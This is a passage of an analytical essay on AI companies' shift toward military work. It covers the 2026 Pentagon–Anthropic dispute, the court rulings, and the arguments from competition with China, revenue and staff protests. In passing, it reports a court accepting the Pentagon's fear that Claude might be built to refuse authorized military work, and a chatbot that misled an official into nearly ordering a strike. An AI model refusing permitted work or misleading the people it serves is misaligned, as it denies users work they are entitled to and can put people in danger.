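The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not set military policy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a vendor's control over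 lawful uses creates uncertainty in military operations.

The Pentagon therefore had good reason to choose another supplier, since no commander would want to phone a software company in the middle of an operation, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. But Hegseth wanted to do more than switch. On February 24, according to the district court, he told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" and gave it three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. The two threats seem hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was essential.

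Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. He issued the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received it the next day. The gap between the announcement and the formal designation may be why some reports date it to February and others to March. On the morning of March 4, Michael was still sending Amodei contract language and writing that "we are very close here".

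### OpenAI's limits and the lawful-use agreements

OpenAI reportedly completed its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI told The Intercept that the signed agreement forbids using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions.

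Those limits sound much like the ones Anthropic lost its business over. OpenAI's may mostly repeat what the law already requires, which could explain why the Pentagon accepted them, since it would have given up little. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards were "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge of a rival's deal. The oversight section, which might settle the question, is redacted.

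Limits like these are hard to check once a model is on a classified network. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Claude, despite Hegseth's ban, in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI's engineers may see more if they work alongside military users, but their job would be to help the military use the system.

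The Pentagon also reached agreements with Google and xAI for classified work. In May 2026 it cleared eight companies, not including Anthropic, for its classified networks. The terms let the military use a model for any lawful purpose, replacing limits set by the developer.

### The courts disagree

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and on March 9 the company challenged them in two courts. The main rulings came in this order:

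- March 26: the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* described the case as touching on "an important public debate" about who decides which uses of AI are safe.
- April 8: the D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It was reluctant to interfere in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.
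- August 27: Judge Rita Lin of the San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She struck down the designation before her and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.
- September 25: the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

The judges disagreed about whether the Pentagon had reason to fear Anthropic. Lin found that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had it. She wrote that the government had stopped pressing its claim of a "backdoor" and was arguing mainly that it did not trust Anthropic. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism.

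Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court's majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the military considered authorized (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

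Lin's finding about access only partly answers Katsas. Anthropic cannot alter a model that the Pentagon is already running, but it trains the next one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers do test each new version before approving it, and Lin noted that the government had not explained why those tests would miss a problem.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

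Even if Anthropic won, it might not get its Pentagon work back, since Lin had accepted that the military could choose its own suppliers. Michael told reporters that by September 10 the Pentagon had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

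## The argument from competition with China, and other explanations

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business even though Amodei shared the other companies' main public reason for seeking defense work, that democracies must stay ahead of China in AI. Whether that argument justifies defense work is a separate question from whether it explains why the companies changed their rules.

### What the leaders argued

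In a Washington Post article on July 25, 2024, Altman argued that either the United States and its allies would lead in AI or authoritarian governments would use it to expand their power, and that "there is no third option". He said that if those governments got ahead, they could force companies to hand over user data and could build new cyberweapons, as Ma reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (2024).

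Clegg was more concerned with software standards. He expected an open-source standard for AI to spread around the world, as Linux and Android had, whether or not the United States took part. He thought manufacturing, finance and online commerce would come to depend on it, so he wanted it to be American.

Google deleted its list of forbidden applications in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who heads its AI lab Google DeepMind, and senior vice president James Manyika explained the new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*, writing that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with democratic values should build AI that supports national security. OpenAI had published almost the same sentence in October 2024, including a list of values that ended with "respect for human rights".

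Amodei made the most openly military version of the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. He proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly and keep advanced chips from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain "robust military superiority (the stick)" and share its benefits with countries that supported them (the carrot). He hoped that even their worst adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing.

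In March 2025 Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sent the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan. He wanted the plan to ensure that American-led AI "continues to prevail over CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party).

Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Powerful AI will give whoever leads in it a large military and political advantage.
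2. China could take the lead, and its government would use that advantage to repress its own people and coerce other countries.
3. Democracies should therefore stay ahead.
4. To be safe, they need their armed forces and intelligence agencies to use the best models.
5. Those agencies would be noticeably worse off if a particular company refused to supply them.
6. Democratic governments can be trusted not to abuse what they get.
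7. So the company should allow defense work.

The leaders mostly argued that democracies should lead in AI, which many opponents of defense work could accept. Justifying a Pentagon contract also depends on claims about whether the military needs the technology, how much difference one company makes, and whether governments can be trusted. Amodei discussed these claims at greater length than the other leaders did.

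### Whether a lead in AI requires defense work

Altman's article called for better security for AI developers, many more data centers and power plants, rules on exports and foreign investment, and new ways to set international norms. An AI company could support all four and still ban military use. The same is true of export controls, the measure Amodei considered most important, because they don't depend on companies' usage policies. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that China could match the most powerful American AI only if it got millions of advanced chips, and that only well-enforced export controls could stop it from getting them.

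The companies reply, reasonably, that a country with the best models may still be unable to defend itself with them. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that only comparably powerful AI could stop AI-run drones and cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) adds that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. According to the paper, the PLA was already buying commercial systems, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

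An army gains little from a California company building the best models if it can't use them. This shows that developers should supply something, but not what they should supply. Amodei's rule was to use AI for national defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He considered mass surveillance of citizens clearly unacceptable, but thought autonomous weapons were a harder case because democracies might need them.

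More AI in the armed forces can also make a country less safe, even when the aim is protection from China. According to CNN reporting recounted by Reason, an official at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot in 2026 to help write a report about a Chinese ship taking nuclear weapons parts to Iran. The military nearly attacked the ship before it realized that the chatbot had misled the official.

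The incident also supports Lucy Suchman's objection to OpenAI's revised policy, that a ban on weapons means little if the command systems around them are exempt. The chatbot almost caused a strike by helping to write an intelligence report, though it is not a weapon. Heidy Khlaaf's complaint that developers have a conflict of interest in judging their own products matters more if errors can come this close to causing a strike.

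Defenders of military work answer that refusing it can also lead to deaths. Robert Work, who started Project Maven as deputy defense secretary, accepted that it might lead to "us taking a shot" but said it "could easily save lives", as quoted in BloombergQuint's *Ex-Defense Official ‘Alarmed’ About Google Retreat From AI Plan*. He said that Google's employees had created a "moral hazard" for themselves. Defense One headlined its 2018 report *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work*. The military will still fight if an engineer declines to improve its software, and soldiers or bystanders may be harmed because the software is worse.

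### Whether one company's refusal makes a difference

People often say that if one company refuses defense work, another will do it, and this happened when Google withdrew from Maven. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts that Palantir quickly took over Google's contract, and that Microsoft and Amazon later worked on the program too. The Maven Smart System, the command platform that grew out of the project, has since helped the military carry out strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran.

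Claude seems to have been harder to replace. Toh and Mullins wrote in October 2026 that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute. But the reports they cite about the military's trouble removing Claude are from March, and by September Emil Michael was saying that most of the classified work had moved. The switch was probably slow and annoying, but possible.

A company can't fully rely on both the argument that a rival company would supply the model anyway and the argument about China. If a rival would soon supply an equally good model, the country loses little when one company abstains, so national survival isn't at stake. If the country would lose a lot, abstaining has an effect, and the company has some power to set conditions. The argument about China works better against a refusal by all the leading developers at once. The industry was closer to that in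 2023, when OpenAI and Meta both had bans on military use, than in 2018.

Open-weight models raise a different problem because both sides can use them. The PLA researchers who adapted Llama 2 did not need Meta's cooperation, and Clegg did not mention them in his announcement three days after the Reuters report. In Meta's defense, its ban on military use restrained only people who respected the license, so until November 2024 it probably held back American agencies more than Chinese ones. An exception for the Pentagon made sense on those grounds.

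Clegg's argument about a world standard adds little to this, because it is a reason to give Llama to as many people as possible, which Meta was already doing, and it would apply even if no army used the model. His forecast has also become less certain. Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter because it sells closed models, observed in May 2026 that businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models more slowly than the best closed ones, and that Chinese developers seemed to be starting to keep their best models to themselves.

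### Whether the argument makes the race more dangerous

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark called Amodei's strategy "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests". One common worry about such strategies is that each country will see the other's preparations as a threat and speed up its own. Another is that the leading country, knowing its advantage may not last, will be tempted to use force while it can.

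Anthropic argues that a close race is the most dangerous kind. If Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release new models without careful testing, and governments may be afraid to regulate AI. Anthropic hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months, which it thinks would also help the United States influence AI safety in China. It notes that Beijing began its major chip programs years before the export controls, which suggests that American policy did not start the race.

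Much depends on what the leader would do with the extra time. A lead over China would not relieve the pressure that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google put on one another. In its paper, Anthropic also asks policymakers to speed up AI adoption in democracies, so the paper is not simply a plan for buying time.

Other critics object to dividing the world into good and bad governments. A writer in Current Affairs accused Amodei of having a "shockingly simplistic view of international relations" and of wanting to hand a terrible power to a military under President Trump's command. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* was milder, calling his June 2026 essay "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

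The criticism is a little unfair to Amodei. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he ranked democracies second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among those he feared might use AI to seize or abuse power. He explained that AI tools need few people to operate them, so a government could use them to get around the safeguards that keep an army from turning on its own citizens. Anthropic's two limits are consistent with that worry. The criticism applies better to Lehane. He listed preventing governments from using AI to control their citizens as a democratic principle, but his proposals were mostly about helping American AI companies grow and sell.

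### What the dates show

People were already using the argument from competition with China in 2018, so fear of China explains the companies' later rule changes only if something about China changed shortly before them. On June 26, 2018, less than four weeks after Google announced its withdrawal from Maven, Work told a conference that the company was indirectly helping China's military. Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018) reported that Google was opening an AI center in Beijing and that, under China's policy of "civil-military fusion," the PLA had relationships with every major company and university.

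In response to such charges, Google said that it was not working with the Chinese military and that it did work with the Pentagon, in areas such as cybersecurity and health care. Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military technology, saw no definitive public evidence that Google's activities had directly benefited China's military, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*. The argument did not lead Google to return to Maven.

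Two later shocks also came too early to explain the timing of Meta's reversal. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China that October. Meta wrote its ban on military use of Llama in July 2023, 17 months after the invasion. The war may still have made defense work more respectable over time, and Amodei has cited the importance of drones in Ukraine's defense.

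Altman's article came six months after OpenAI dropped its ban. In January 2024, a spokesperson cited simpler rules and projects such as cybersecurity as the reasons for the change. Altman may already have held his view of China then, but an article published after the change is weak evidence of why OpenAI made it.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which caused alarm in the United States. The release came too late to influence OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, but it could have influenced Google, which changed its principles about two weeks later. However, Hassabis and Manyika did not mention DeepSeek or China and wrote only of "a global competition".

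The result of the November 2024 presidential election cannot explain these decisions either, because they came before it. OpenAI edited its policy under President Biden, Anthropic announced its first exceptions in June 2024, and Meta opened Llama to defense agencies the day before the vote. A company could have been expecting a Trump victory, but Biden's administration also wanted AI for national security. When it issued its memorandum on the subject in October 2024, OpenAI welcomed the chance to "support more national security work".

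The election probably had more to do with what happened afterward. Google deleted its list two weeks after Trump took office, and his administration later insisted on lawful-use terms. OpenAI's language also changed. Its October 2024 statement referred to democracies and adversaries but not to China, while Lehane's letter opened with a quotation from Trump and named the Chinese Communist Party in its first paragraph.

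### A new product, money and standing

A simpler difference between 2018 and 2024 is that the companies had something new to sell. Hassabis and Manyika wrote that Google revised its principles partly because AI had become a general-purpose technology that countless organizations used. Hays reported in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies* (2024) that by late 2024 Pentagon agencies were testing models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, often for dull tasks such as sorting data. A developer could win military customers with a product it had already built, and a total ban on military use now meant turning away a lot of ordinary office work.

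Hays also emphasized money. AI was very expensive to develop and run, companies were under pressure to show returns, and investors liked Pentagon contracts because they could bring in revenue for years. One venture capitalist told Hays that attitudes had begun to shift about two years earlier, when the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published an essay arguing that defense technology companies served the national interest.

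The July 2025 contracts, capped at $200 million each, were too small to explain much by themselves. OpenAI said in June 2025 that its revenue was running at about $10 billion a year, and Anthropic put its own rate at more than $5 billion that August. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million with each company within a year, it would have added only about 2 percent to OpenAI's revenue and 4 percent to Anthropic's. Some drone companies depend far more on military money. One investor told the journalist Sharon Weinberger that his drone companies had gone from seeking delivery work for Walmart to getting 90 percent of their revenue from the military, according to Reason's review of her book.

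Anthropic may have lost money on its China policy. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company gave up "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He gave no breakdown, but if the figure is right, the lost revenue was probably more than the Pentagon contract could have paid. That is some evidence that Amodei's concern about China is sincere.

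Later contracts could be worth far more. "Once you get in, you want to expand," a former defense official told Hays. Microsoft and Amazon, the largest investors in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, also sell cloud computing to the Pentagon, and popular AI models make those services more attractive.

Good standing in Washington may be worth even more. Lehane's letter used competition with China to argue for protection from state AI laws, the right to train models on copyrighted material, help with building data centers, and faster security clearances. He wrote that without access to copyrighted data, the race "is effectively over". *OpenAI #11*, a commentary on the letter, said an unkind person would call much of it "corporate jingoistic propaganda" and described OpenAI's goal as freedom from regulation. Lehane may believe the argument, but OpenAI uses it to support so many things it wants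 that it is poor evidence of why the company pursued any one of them.

Anthropic later learned how bad standing with the Pentagon could hurt a company. Hegseth threatened to cut it off from every military contractor, though Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, reassured customers that the supply chain designation applied only to their use of Claude in Pentagon contracts.

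### Why staff protests became less effective

In 2018 Google's leaders had a strong reason to avoid defense work: thousands of their employees objected. Later protests were smaller.

| Letter | Signers | Main demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | More than 4,000 | Cancel Maven and never build warfare technology | Google finished the contract, sought no follow-on and gave up AI for weapons |
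| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Nearly 200 | End military access to DeepMind's technology | No change in policy |
| Google, 2026 | Close to 600, later about 1,000 | Reject a deal for classified military use | Google went ahead |

DeepMind's staff had a special grievance because Google had reportedly promised when it bought the lab in 2014 never to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, according to Hays. About 5 percent of the lab's staff signed the May 2024 letter, and some signers told Time that August that management had given them no meaningful response.

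The 2026 letter followed leaks about a deal that would let the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military, as Nolan reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He complained publicly that Google could not veto how the Pentagon used its models and had agreed to change their safety filters on request.

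Signatures may have fallen for reasons other than growing support for defense work among employees. Another DeepMind researcher told Fortune that some employees didn't know about the letter or the deal. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, said the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organize. She also thought layoffs had weakened tech workers' bargaining position.

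These changes fit the dates better than the China argument does, at least for Google and Meta, which both laid off many workers after the pandemic. They explain less about OpenAI and Anthropic, which were growing quickly. Weak protests also don't explain why a company would want defense work, since they only remove an obstacle to it.

Employees had more success when customers joined them. After OpenAI signed its classified deal in February 2026, some staff objected, at least one senior employee resigned, and users boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it, but did not cancel it.
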